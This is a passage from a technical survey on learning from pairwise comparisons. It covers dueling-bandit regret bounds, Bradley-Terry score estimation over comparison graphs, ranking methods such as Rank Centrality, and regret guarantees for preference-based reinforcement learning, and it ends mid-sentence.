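For any inferior option i, we can define a second world that is identical except that i wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each option that beats it in the real world. In the second world i is the best option, so the learner must compare i with itself in nearly every round, while in the real world it must hardly ever do so. The learner must therefore distinguish the two worlds very reliably from its record of comparisons. If it wrongly dismissed i in the second world with probability T^(−0.9), its expected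 regret there would be of order T^0.1, which is already too much. The probability of error must be close to 1/T, and that requires a log-likelihood ratio of about log T between the worlds.

A comparison of i with j adds, on average,

d(p, ½) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))

to this log-likelihood ratio, where p is the real probability that i beats j. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin with probability p and a fair coin. If N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, the learner therefore needs

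Σⱼ N_ij d(p_ij, ½) ≥ log T

for every inferior option i, up to terms that matter less and less as T grows. Here j runs over the options that beat i. Each comparison costs (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2, so the learner does best to use the opponent that gives the most evidence per unit of regret. The total regret is then at least

log T · Σᵢ minⱼ (Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / (2d(p_ij, ½)).

When the better of two options wins with probability 0.6, d(0.4, ½) is 0.0201. For T = 10,000, log T is 9.21, so the learner needs 9.21/0.0201 ≈ 457 comparisons. Each adds 0.1/2 = 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 23. These figures are leading terms for large T, not strict limits at 10,000 rounds. The margin in Interleaved Filter takes about 1,060 comparisons to shrink to 0.1. After 457 comparisons, the estimate of the reward difference is still rather imprecise. The true value is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and the 95% margin of error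 is about 0.19.

Usually the best opponent for ruling out an option is a* itself, because a* has no deficit. Komiyama and colleagues constructed an exception with four options. Option 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time. Among the others, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, ruling out option 2 by comparing it with option 1 takes 457 comparisons and adds 23 to the regret. Comparing it with option 4 adds twice as much regret per comparison but takes only 25 comparisons, for a total of 2.5.

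Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, RMED, adds up this evidence directly. For each option it sums n · d(p̂, ½) over the opponents that are ahead of it, where p̂ is the option's observed win rate against that opponent, and it keeps testing the option until the sum exceeds the current leader's by roughly log t. The simplest variant mostly uses the leader as the opponent. Another variant, RMED2FH, first estimates which opponent can rule out each option with the least regret, and its own regret matches the lower bound, including the constant. In simulations, the simplest variant had less than half the regret of RUCB on four of five datasets. The exception was the cyclic example, where a variant that looks for the least-regret opponent did much better.

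The lower bound stays the same if the learner knows that the options have a true order, but a learner who knows that the Bradley-Terry model holds may need fewer comparisons. The proof changes the probabilities for comparisons involving one option and leaves the rest alone. This usually breaks the condition on cycles in the previous section, so a learner who knows the model holds can usually rule out the changed probabilities. With two options, knowing the model holds makes no difference, because any probability fits some pair of scores.

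### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose 40% of users rank three search functions in the order A, B, C, another 40% in the order B, C, A, and 20% in the order C, A, B. Each user's ranking is consistent, yet a random user prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.8 and C to A with probability 0.6. No function beats both of the others, so there is no a* against which to measure the deficit. Theorists have borrowed several replacements for a* from voting theory and game theory.

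| Winner | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | None |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | All three tie |
| Borda | Has the highest average probability of beating the others | B, with 0.6 against 0.5 for A and 0.4 for C |
| Von Neumann | A lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against every option | A with probability 3/5, B and C with 1/5 each |

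Under the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest reward wins by all four definitions. When the model doesn't hold, a learner that fits it anyway in effect chooses one of these definitions. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the options by total wins, as Zermelo showed, so here it would give the highest score to B, the Borda winner. But 60% of users prefer A to B, so A would become the Borda winner if the company withdrew C.

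Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users choosing between it and the Borda winner would pick it, and would not care how either fares against a third option. That argument does not help when no Condorcet winner exists, but this was rare in their data. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of the 64 retrieval functions had a Condorcet winner, while the share with a complete order fell quickly as the subsets grew.

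A Copeland winner always exists, though it may not be unique. In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa measure regret by how many more opponents beat the chosen options than beat a Copeland winner. They prove a lower bound that again grows as log T, but its constant is harder to compute. A single defeat no longer rules an option out, so the learner must compare full records of wins and losses.

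### Borrowing from ordinary bandits

Researchers had studied ordinary bandits for decades, and their algorithms can be applied to duels by comparing each option with a random opponent and counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average payoff of an option is then its Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm will find the Borda winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the option with the highest reward. But every round uses a random opponent, which is often a bad option, so strong regret grows in proportion to T.

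The opponent has to improve as well to avoid this. Komiyama and colleagues report that Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed three such algorithms in 2014, called Doubler, MultiSBM and Sparring. In Sparring, two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose an option, and the one whose option wins receives the payoff. Each algorithm's payoffs then depend on the other's choices, whereas the standard guarantees assume payoffs from a fixed distribution. MultiSBM has a proven regret bound of order K log T, while for Sparring, Komiyama and colleagues cite simulations in which it outperformed Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean. All three assume that each option has an underlying utility, which rules out cycles.

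### Options with features

A bound proportional to K is of little use when the learner rarely sees the same option twice, for example when it compares answers to ever-changing questions. In a contextual dueling bandit, each round brings a new set of options, each with d known features. An option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) describes MaxInP, an algorithm Aadirupa Saha published in 2021. In each round, MaxInP keeps the options that may still be the best and shows the two whose reward difference is most uncertain.

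The choice looks reckless, but it has a clear rationale. Let w be the uncertainty of the chosen pair, measured by how little the past comparisons say about its combination of features, and let β be the factor that turns w into a margin of error for the reward difference. The best option is still in the running, with high probability, and no remaining pair is more uncertain than the chosen one. Every remaining option is therefore within 2βw of the best, and so is the average of the two that the learner shows. Each comparison also reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. The sum of w² over all rounds is at most of order d log T, so the sum of w is at most of order √(dT log T). Since β is of order κ√(d log T), the regret is at most of order

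κd√T,

up to logarithmic factors. The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the allowed reward differences. It is 57 if differences can reach 4, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

Regret grows as √T instead of log T because the gap between the best option and the rest is not assumed to be fixed. In the two-option problem, the lower bound on regret is roughly log T/(4Δ), which rises as the gap Δ shrinks, until the number of comparisons required reaches T. For T = 10,000, this happens at a gap of about 0.02, with a regret of about 107. At the worst gap for each T, regret grows roughly as √T.

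The regret rate is settled down to its constant for a fixed list of options with a Condorcet winner, but it is less settled for options with features. The regret bound for the algorithm that Deb and colleagues propose still has κd√T as its leading term. The bound for their second algorithm, which does not require rewards to be linear in the features, also grows with κ. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) gives bounds that depend on how variable the comparison outcomes are. Other researchers have extended the contextual setting to whole trajectories and to the training of language models.

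Deb and colleagues also address the recklessness by requiring the better option in each pair to be, in total over all rounds, nearly as good as what an existing system would have shown. Ordinary bandit algorithms can enforce such a rule by keeping a running total of reward, but adding the same constant to every reward leaves comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can't determine that total. Deb and colleagues show that using a standard safety test from ordinary bandits can lead to regret proportional to T, even if the learner knows the existing system's rewards exactly. They instead score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on reward differences. When the rule allows no more risk, their algorithm pairs the existing system's option with an informative alternative, because comparing that option with itself would provide no information.

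### From win probability to reward

The contextual bounds measure regret in reward, while those for a fixed list of options measure it in win probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model the two are closely related. Suppose an option's reward is z below the best, with z between 0 and some limit B. Its deficit is σ(z) − ½, which by the mean value theorem equals z · σ′(s) for some s between 0 and z. The slope σ′ is never more than ¼, and over this range it is never less than 1/κ. Therefore

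4Δ(a) ≤ z ≤ κΔ(a).

Adding this up over both options and all rounds shows that regret in reward is between 4 and κ times the regret in win probability. If one grows more slowly than T, so does the other. In the two-option example, a regret of 23 in win probability corresponds to about 93 in reward. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove a version for scores between −1 and 1, with factors of 2 and 2(e + 1) ≈ 7.4.

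The upper factor κ is valid but very loose. Because σ flattens out, the ratio of z to the deficit is largest at z = B, where it equals B/(σ(B) − ½), or about 2B for large B. For B = 4 the ratio is 8.3 while κ is 57, and for B = 10 it is 20 while κ is 22,000. An option 10 below the best loses to it hardly more often than one 4 below, so win probability understates how bad the worse option is, but only by a factor that grows in proportion to the reward range. The exponential κ in the contextual bounds enters instead through β, the margin of error for the rewards, because large gaps take so many comparisons to measure.

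## From 2012: how many comparisons it takes to estimate scores

In a dueling bandit, the learner sees each answer before choosing the next pair. Much real data instead comes in one batch, such as a season of chess results or a file of judgments from an annotation company. The goal in this passive problem is to estimate the scores of m items accurately from n comparisons on pairs fixed beforehand. Ford's condition determines whether finite estimates exist, but not how close they are likely to be to the true scores.

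### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the judge compares a and b, whose scores differ by z. Let y be 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wins with probability p = σ(z), and the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to z is y − p. The Fisher information of the comparison is the variance of this derivative:

I(z) = p(1 − p) = σ′(z).

Information adds up over independent comparisons, so after N comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(N · I(z)).

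| Reward difference | Probability that the better item wins | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

When two items' scores differ by 5, the worse item wins about once in 150 comparisons, and when they differ by 6, about once in 400, so comparing such pairs gives little information about the size of the gap.

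The curvature constant κ, which appeared in the regret bounds for options with features, is the reciprocal of the lowest information any allowed pair can have. If no two scores differ by more than R, then

κ = 1/σ′(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R).

This is 4 for R = 0, 9.5 for R = 2 and 150 for R = 5. Theorems that contain κ usually treat every pair as if it were the most lopsided one, so they tend to be pessimistic when most pairs are close.

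Using intermediate items can reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large gap. Suppose ten items are spaced 1 apart, so the two at the ends differ by 9. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 810,000 direct comparisons. Comparing only neighbours and adding up the nine gaps takes about 41,200 in total. Using two intermediate items to make three steps of 3 takes about 19,900. Shorter steps give more information per comparison, but each step adds its own error.

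### Ten nearly equal items

When the items are nearly equal, every comparison has information of about ¼, and only the choice of pairs matters. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, explain the effect of that choice with an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire whose conductance is its information, I(z). The variance of an estimated score difference is approximately the effective resistance between the two items. Variances add along a path, as resistances do in series, and parallel paths reduce the variance.

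Suppose the judge compares ten such items along a chain, with n/9 comparisons for each of the nine neighbouring pairs. Each estimated gap has variance 4/(n/9) = 36/n. The estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of the nine gaps, so its variance is 324/n. A standard error of 0.1 means a variance of 0.01, which takes 32,400 comparisons.

Now suppose the judge spreads the comparisons over all 45 pairs. The direct comparisons between the end items would give a variance of 180/n by themselves. There are also eight two-step paths, one through each other item, with a variance of 360/n each. Adding the conductances gives

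n/180 + 8 · n/360 = n/36,

so the variance is 36/n, and 3,600 comparisons are enough. Only 80 of them are between the end items. For m items the chain takes m − 1 times as many comparisons as the full set of pairs.

For the same n, the chain measures the difference between neighbouring items as precisely as the full design measures any pair. It is less precise for the two end items because their estimated difference adds up nine errors. In a star, the judge compares every other item with one reference item, so the estimated difference between any two of those other items adds up only two errors. Measuring that difference takes 7,200 comparisons.

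### The Laplacian and its second eigenvalue

To treat an arbitrary comparison graph, theorists use its Laplacian L, a table with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of the n comparisons that involve that item. Each other entry is minus the fraction that pair the two items. For any list of numbers v, one per item,

vᵀLv = (1/n) Σ (v_a − v_b)²,

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If v holds the errors in the fitted scores, vᵀLv is the mean squared error in the differences between compared items.

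Adding the same error to every score leaves all differences unchanged, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is 0. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the smallest value of vᵀLv when the entries of v sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. If the graph is not connected, as with the red and white wines, λ₂ is 0. It is largest, at 2/(m − 1), when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. For ten items that is 0.222, compared with 0.111 for the star and 0.011 for the chain. On the chain, errors that rise gradually from one end to the other can be large overall but barely change the difference between any two neighbours.

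### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study how small a method can keep the worst-case expected total squared error when the scores lie within a given range. They derive an upper bound by analysing maximum likelihood, using strong convexity, which means that a function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount.

Let ℓ be the average negative log-likelihood, r the true scores, r̂ the fitted ones and Δ = r̂ − r, with both sets of scores centred on zero. Along each compared pair, the curvature of ℓ is at least 1/κ. Therefore

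(1/κ) ΔᵀLΔ ≤ (∇ℓ(r̂) − ∇ℓ(r))ᵀΔ ≤ −∇ℓ(r)ᵀΔ,

where the last step holds because r̂ minimises ℓ. The gradient at the true scores consists only of noise. It averages n terms of the form y − p, each with variance at most ¼, and they can push the estimate in m − 1 independent directions. For the logistic link, this leads to

E[ΔᵀLΔ] ≤ κ²(m − 1)/(4n).

The shape of the graph does not appear here, so every connected graph has the same guarantee for the pairs it contains. It enters in the next step, because ΔᵀLΔ is at least λ₂ times the total squared error:

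E‖Δ‖² ≤ κ²(m − 1)/(4λ₂n).

The journal version, Shah et al., covers many link functions at once. Its general factor is looser and grows as κ⁴ for the logistic link.

The lower bound uses Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify one of M candidates from data. The proof constructs a number of candidate score lists that grows exponentially with m. Any two lists are far apart, yet they produce similar data. A method that always came close to the true scores could pick out the right list. But if the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the candidates' data distributions is D, every method picks the wrong list with probability at least

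1 − (D + log 2)/log M.

The divergence between two lists that differ by v is at most proportional to n · vᵀLv. The proof uses lists that differ mainly in directions where L has small eigenvalues, so the data are similar even though the scores differ a lot. Therefore, for a fixed score range and large enough n, the total squared error of any method is at least of order max(m², 1/λ₂)/n.

The two bounds agree when 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to m, as it does for the full set of pairs, the star and expanders, which are sparse graphs with no bottlenecks. The total squared error is then of order m²/n, or m/n per item, so the number of comparisons per item needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of items.

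For a chain, λ₂ shrinks as 1/m³, so the lower bound is of order m³/n and the upper bound of order m⁴/n. The same gap exists for a ring and for two dense groups joined by a single pair. The gap arises because the upper bound uses the error of the worst-measured direction for all m − 1 directions.

Shah and colleagues conjectured that the correct rate is the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, divided by n. They proved this for judges who report numerical differences with normal errors. For ten items compared in a chain, the sum is 148.5, while the corresponding term in the upper bound, (m − 1)/λ₂, is 827. When all pairs are compared, both are 40.5. The usual large-sample approximation supports the conjecture. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* proves one direction by improving the lower bound. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise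 Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) gives an algorithm whose relative error grows as the square root of the graph's resistance, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors once the judge has compared each pair often enough.

Shah and colleagues also ran experiments with people to test how the choice of graph affects the error. For each of three tasks (estimating areas, ages and distances), they randomly assigned 140 online workers to one of five graphs. As the theory predicts, the full set of pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, although the workers' answers may not have followed the model.

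With normal errors and a fixed score range, the error in the estimated scores depends on m and n in the same way whether people give scores or comparisons, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each answer is. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons gave about half the mean squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a slightly smaller one for the pitch of piano notes. The two methods were about equal for counting spelling mistakes. When workers' distance estimates are converted into comparisons, 20% are wrong according to the 2015 paper, while the group's 2014 paper reported 46%. Direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, so their advantage in the raw answers was much smaller than the 2014 figure suggested.

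### Rank Centrality

Maximum likelihood is not the only method that comes near these limits. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, estimate the strengths e^r with a random walk from item to item:

1. Let D be the largest number of opponents any item has. From the current item i, pick each of its opponents with probability 1/D, and stay at i if no opponent comes up.
2. If the pick is j, move to j with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that j won. Otherwise stay at i.
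3. Repeat. The long-run share of time spent at each item is its estimated strength.

Suppose the win rates match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly and the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its strength u. The flow from i to j is then proportional to u_i · u_j/(u_i + u_j), the same as the flow from j to i, so the proportions don't change. If a beats b in 7 of 10 comparisons, the walk spends 70% of its time at a and 30% at b. The log of the ratio of these times is 0.85, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the score difference. With more items, a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

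Negahban and colleagues prove a bound for random designs, in which each pair enters the data with probability d/m and the judge compares it k times. If d and kd are large enough multiples of log m, the relative error in the strengths is, with high probability, at most of order

b^(5/2) √(log m/(kd)),

where b = e^R is the largest allowed ratio of strengths. The total number of comparisons is about mkd/2, so for a fixed b and a fixed relative accuracy, order m log m comparisons are enough. Random designs can hardly do with fewer, because with fewer than about (m log m)/2 random pairs some item will probably have no comparisons at all. Negahban and colleagues also show that no method can have an error below order 1/√(kd), which leaves a gap of √(log m). Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, later closed this gap for the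 random-walk method.

The rates are more informative than the constants. Negahban and colleagues' bound for maximum likelihood with random pairs is

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ 6κ√(m² log m/n),

with probability at least 1 − 2/m. For 100 items with R = 2, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 per score takes about 150 million comparisons. The large-sample approximation gives at most about 47,000. In simulations with 400 items, about 60 opponents per item and 32 comparisons per pair, the errors of both methods were almost indistinguishable from the Cramér-Rao bound, a limit on unbiased estimators that follows from the Fisher information. The theorem for Rank Centrality does not cover this case at all, since its conditions would require more than 500 opponents per item.

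In experiments by Negahban and colleagues, Rank Centrality ran about ten times as fast as maximum likelihood, but it is just as vulnerable to sparse data. They applied it to the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, with 83 drivers and 36 races. The driver it ranked first had entered only one race and finished fourth. When they moved each observed win rate closer to ½, he dropped to eleventh, and the top two places went to drivers who had entered every race.

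### Finding the order or the best items

Often only the order matters, and two items are hardest to order when their scores are close, whereas the gap between them is hardest to measure when it is large. If the scores differ by 5, one comparison orders the items correctly 99.3% of the time, but measuring the gap takes 15,000 comparisons. If they differ by 0.1, 400 comparisons measure the gap with the same standard error, but it takes about 1,540 for a 97.5% chance of ordering the items correctly.

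Pukdee and colleagues note that fitted scores rank two items correctly whenever the error in the estimated score difference is smaller than the true difference. Their bound on ranking accuracy therefore depends on the true score differences and on how well the comparisons connect the items. When each item has its own score, their measure of connection reduces to λ₂. The measure also applies to rewards computed from features or by neural networks.

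To find the K best items, the learner must distinguish the item ranked K from the one ranked K + 1. Chen and Suh's *Spectral MLE* (2015) shows that the number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between their scores, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Ties among the top K do not make the task harder.

Even when the total squared error is small, one item's score can be far enough off to put it on the wrong side of the cut. If the total is 1 for 100 items, every score may be off by 0.1, or 99 may be exact and one off by 1. Chen and Suh therefore control the largest error in any single score. Their algorithm starts with scores from a method such as Rank Centrality. It then calculates the most likely score for each item given the current scores of the others, and uses this to correct scores that are far off.

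Chen and colleagues later proved that the correction is unnecessary. When the score range is fixed and pairs are chosen at random, either a random-walk method alone or maximum likelihood with a penalty on large scores finds the top K items with the fewest comparisons possible, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses a leave-one-out argument to bound how much one item's results can affect the other estimates.

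Most sharp results about the largest error still assume that every pair is equally likely to enter the data, as *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) points out. Han and colleagues drop this assumption. For a bounded score range and a sufficiently well-connected graph, they show that with high probability the error in every difference between items i and j is at most of order

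√(R_ij log m) + (log m)²/(nλ₂).

Here R_ij is the effective resistance between the two items when each comparison has conductance 1. The bound allows some items to have far more comparisons than others. It still requires many comparisons for long chains, because the second term is small only if each link has well over m² comparisons. The errors in different links are independent, and the first term requires only somewhat more than m comparisons per link.

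### Counting wins

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) analyses an even simpler method, which ranks items by the number of comparisons they won. It proves that, up to a constant factor, no method can find the top K items with fewer comparisons. The method also runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. The proof places no conditions on the table of win probabilities, so the judge need not follow the Bradley-Terry model or even have transitive preferences.

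Shah and Wainwright call the method Copeland counting, but it finds the items with the highest Borda scores. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better item is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any given opponent, so the ranking by Borda score agrees with the true order.

Counting wins can also mislead when some items face weaker opponents than others, as in Zermelo's unbalanced tournaments. In Negahban and colleagues' simulations, each item met only some of the others, and the error from ranking items by their share of comparisons won did not fall to zero however often the judge repeated the same pairs. The errors of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood kept falling because both methods adjust for the strength of the opponents. They also estimate the gaps between items, which win totals alone cannot provide because converting a 70% win rate into a score difference requires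 a link function.

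## From 2019: regret when whole trajectories are compared

So far the learner could ask the judge to compare any two options. A robot that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories has less control, because it chooses only a policy and the environment determines the resulting trajectory. The judge's answer is still a single bit, and the learner must work out which of the many steps in the two trajectories led to that answer. There are also too many policies to try one by one. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5^100, or about 10^70, ways to assign an action to each state at each step, so a regret bound proportional to the number of policies is useless.

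Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in 2017, but without any guarantee of how fast their method learns. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved what they believed to be the first such guarantee in the field, in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use few comparisons and could run as many simulations as they liked in between. Novoseller and colleagues had in mind experiments with people or physical robots, where a run may be as hard to obtain as a comparison, so they measured regret.

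### Sampling two plausible worlds

Novoseller and colleagues assume that the return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its state-action pairs. If x counts how often the trajectory visits each pair and r lists the rewards, the return is r · x, and a comparison of two trajectories depends only on the difference between their counts. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes through the same doorway. One crosses two carpets and one tiled floor, and the other crosses one carpet and two tiled floors. The counts differ by +1 for carpet, −1 for tiles and 0 for the doorway, so the judge's answer is evidence about the reward for carpet relative to tiles, but not about the doorway. Other pairs of routes give other combinations, and a regression on the differences gradually separates the rewards.

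The link function is linear, so the first trajectory wins with probability ½ + r · (x₁ − x₂), with rewards small enough to keep this between 0 and 1. Ordinary Bayesian linear regression then gives a normal distribution over the rewards, and the observed transitions give a distribution over the environment's dynamics. In each round, the algorithm draws two random sets of rewards and dynamics from these distributions, computes the optimal policy for each, and runs both policies. The judge then compares the two resulting trajectories. Early on, the draws differ a lot, so the policies explore. As data accumulate, both policies converge to the optimal one.

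With high probability, the regret averaged over the prior grows asymptotically as

S√(2AT log A),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of steps. The proof divides the squared expected regret of each round by the information gained about the optimal policy. This ratio is at most SA/2, but when the learner does not know the dynamics, the bound on the ratio holds only in the limit. The theorem therefore gives no figure for any finite T. Standard proofs for linear bandits were no help, because they assume that whatever adds to the regret also teaches the learner something. Here both trajectories add to the regret, but only their difference is informative.

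In simulations, the algorithm learned nearly as well as one that saw the true rewards. On one task, where a small, easily found reward distracts from a large distant one, most versions did better with moderately noisy answers than with nearly error-free ones. Novoseller and colleagues attribute this to the small reward being harder to escape when the answers are very consistent.

### A dueling bandit at every state

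In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) objected that the estimates might take time exponential in the number of steps H to converge. They instead asked how many comparisons a learner needs to find an ε-best policy, whose expected return is within ε of the maximum.

A judge who compares trajectories does not necessarily favour the better policy. Suppose policy A always returns 2, B returns 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1, and C returns 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. A judge who never makes mistakes prefers A's trajectory to B's 60% of the time, B's to C's 64% of the time and C's to A's 60% of the time. B usually loses to A even though it has the highest expected return, 2.2. Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can arise even when the judge ranks individual trajectories perfectly.

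They rule this out by assumption. If one policy's expected return exceeds another's by v from some state, a random trajectory from the better policy must win with probability at least ½ + C₀v, for some constant C₀ > 0. A linear link guarantees this because the average win probability then depends only on the average returns. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the condition can fail. A policy that returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0 is better on average than one that always returns 0.9, but with β = 1 it wins only 36% of comparisons.

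Given the assumption, the learner can avoid searching through all the policies. It works backwards from the last step. At each state it runs a dueling bandit algorithm whose options are the A actions, each followed by the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. The judge must be able to compare partial trajectories that start from the same state. Errors at the H steps add up, so each bandit needs an accuracy of order ε/H, which takes about A(H/ε)² comparisons. Over all S states this comes to

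H²SA/ε²

comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. For 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 200,000, leaving out constants. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of H², or 8,000 in this case.

This version needs a simulator that can start from any state. Without one, the learner gives itself an artificial reward for reaching the state it wants to study and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to get there. The number of comparisons stays the same, but the number of steps in the environment grows as 1/ε³. Another version reduces the steps to order 1/ε² but needs about S/H times as many comparisons. In two small simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' method found better policies than dueling posterior sampling with the same budget, although dueling posterior sampling aims for low regret rather than the best policy.

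### Linear scores with logistic noise

Pacchiano and colleagues bounded regret after any finite number of rounds, and with Bradley-Terry noise. They give each trajectory τ a list φ(τ) of d known features and the score

s(τ) = w* · φ(τ),

with unknown weights w*. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, for example whether the robot ever went back for something it had dropped, so the best policy may depend on the history and not only on the current state. A policy's features φ(π) are the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces. Its expected score is therefore w* · φ(π). The lengths of φ(τ) and w* are at most B and W. Each round adds to the regret the average shortfall of the two policies' expected scores.

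Suppose first that the learner knows the environment's dynamics, so it can compute φ(π) for any policy. Let xᵢ be the feature difference between the two trajectories of round i. In round t, the learner does the following:

1. It fits weights ŵ to the earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖².
2. Since ŵ may be longer than W, it looks for the allowed weights w̄ whose value of g(w) = Σ σ(w · xᵢ)xᵢ + λw is closest to g(ŵ). This projection matches predicted win probabilities, not the weights themselves.
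3. It treats as plausible all weights w with √((w − w̄)ᵀV(w − w̄)) ≤ 2κc_t, where V = κλI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and c_t = √λ W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd))). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are plausible in every round.
4. It keeps every policy that no other policy beats by more than the margin of error.
5. From these it picks the two policies whose feature difference is most uncertain, runs both and asks the judge to compare the trajectories.

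The definition of the confidence set includes the factor κ because comparisons give information about win probabilities, which the learner has to convert into scores. Where σ is flattest, an error of 0.001 in a probability becomes an error of about 0.001κ in a score difference. With score differences of up to 5, κ is 150 and the error is about 0.15.

The learner chooses policies by the same logic as MaxInP in contextual dueling bandits. The judge sees the features of the two trajectories that occurred, but the learner can plan only with average features, so it measures uncertainty with a second matrix V̄, built like V but from those averages. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with high probability, V̄ never exceeds 2V by more than a term of order B²d log T. The extra term widens the margin of error from 2κc_t to 2κc_t + α, where α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

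If u is the uncertainty of the chosen pair, the argument for MaxInP shows that the regret of the round is at most 2(2κc_t + α)u, with high probability. The sum of u over T rounds is at most the square root in the following bound:

R_T ≤ (4κc_T + 2α) · √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd))).

With B and W fixed, the regret grows as κd√T, up to logarithms. As in contextual dueling bandits, one factor of √d comes from the margin of error and the other from the sum of the uncertainties. Earlier lower bounds for linear bandits show that d√T is close to the best possible. The bound does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, because the learner knows the dynamics.

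The number of steps H enters only through B, but κ grows exponentially with B. If each step can add up to 1 to the difference in returns, ten steps allow a difference of 10, and κ is about 22,000. With twenty steps, κ is about 485 million. Theorists removed this exponential dependence on the reward range only later, when they studied how to choose comparisons during training.

The bound's constants are large even when κ is not. For d = 10, B = W = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 100 million rounds have passed. The learner must also search all history-dependent policies in each round. Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret of this search but not its computing time.

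### The price of unknown dynamics

If the learner does not know the dynamics, it estimates them from the transitions it has seen, and computes each policy's average features in the estimated environment. For every state-action pair it adds a bonus that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the pair. These bonuses widen the set of policies that the learner keeps. They also count towards the uncertainty of a pair of policies, so the learner seeks out poorly known parts of the environment as well as informative comparisons. The regret is then at most of order

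κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)S√(AdT),

again up to logarithms. The κd√T term is the price of learning preferences, as before. The others are the price of learning the dynamics. They grow with S and A because the learner has to visit the different state-action pairs, and with H because an error in one transition affects the rest of the trajectory. They contain √d because errors in the estimated features also make the fitted weights less certain.

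In the earlier example of 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and one feature per state-action pair, the three terms are about 12,000√T, 2,000√T and 4,000√T. These are upper bounds with their constants omitted, so their relative sizes are only a rough guide, but they agree with Novoseller and colleagues' expectation that inferring rewards from comparisons is much harder than learning transitions that the learner can observe directly.

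### General function classes

The bound for unknown dynamics is useless when there are millions of states. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, let the learner choose any class of functions for the transitions and any class for the win probabilities, and they do not need a reward. They measure regret in win probability, against a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. They assume this policy exists, but Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that it always does if policies may randomise. It is the von Neumann winner from the section on dueling bandits.

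The eluder dimension replaces the number of features d. It measures how many times a learner can be wrong about a new pair of trajectories despite fitting the earlier ones. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence of trajectory pairs in which, for each pair, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ on this one. For linear functions of d features, it is of order d, up to a logarithm. At the other extreme, if the reward is positive on one unknown trajectory and zero on all others, the dimension is about the number of trajectories, because checking some of them reveals nothing about which of the rest has the positive reward.

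Chen and colleagues estimate the win probabilities and transitions by least squares. Like Pacchiano and colleagues, they discard policies that are clearly worse than another and run the most uncertain pair among the rest. After K rounds the regret is at most of order

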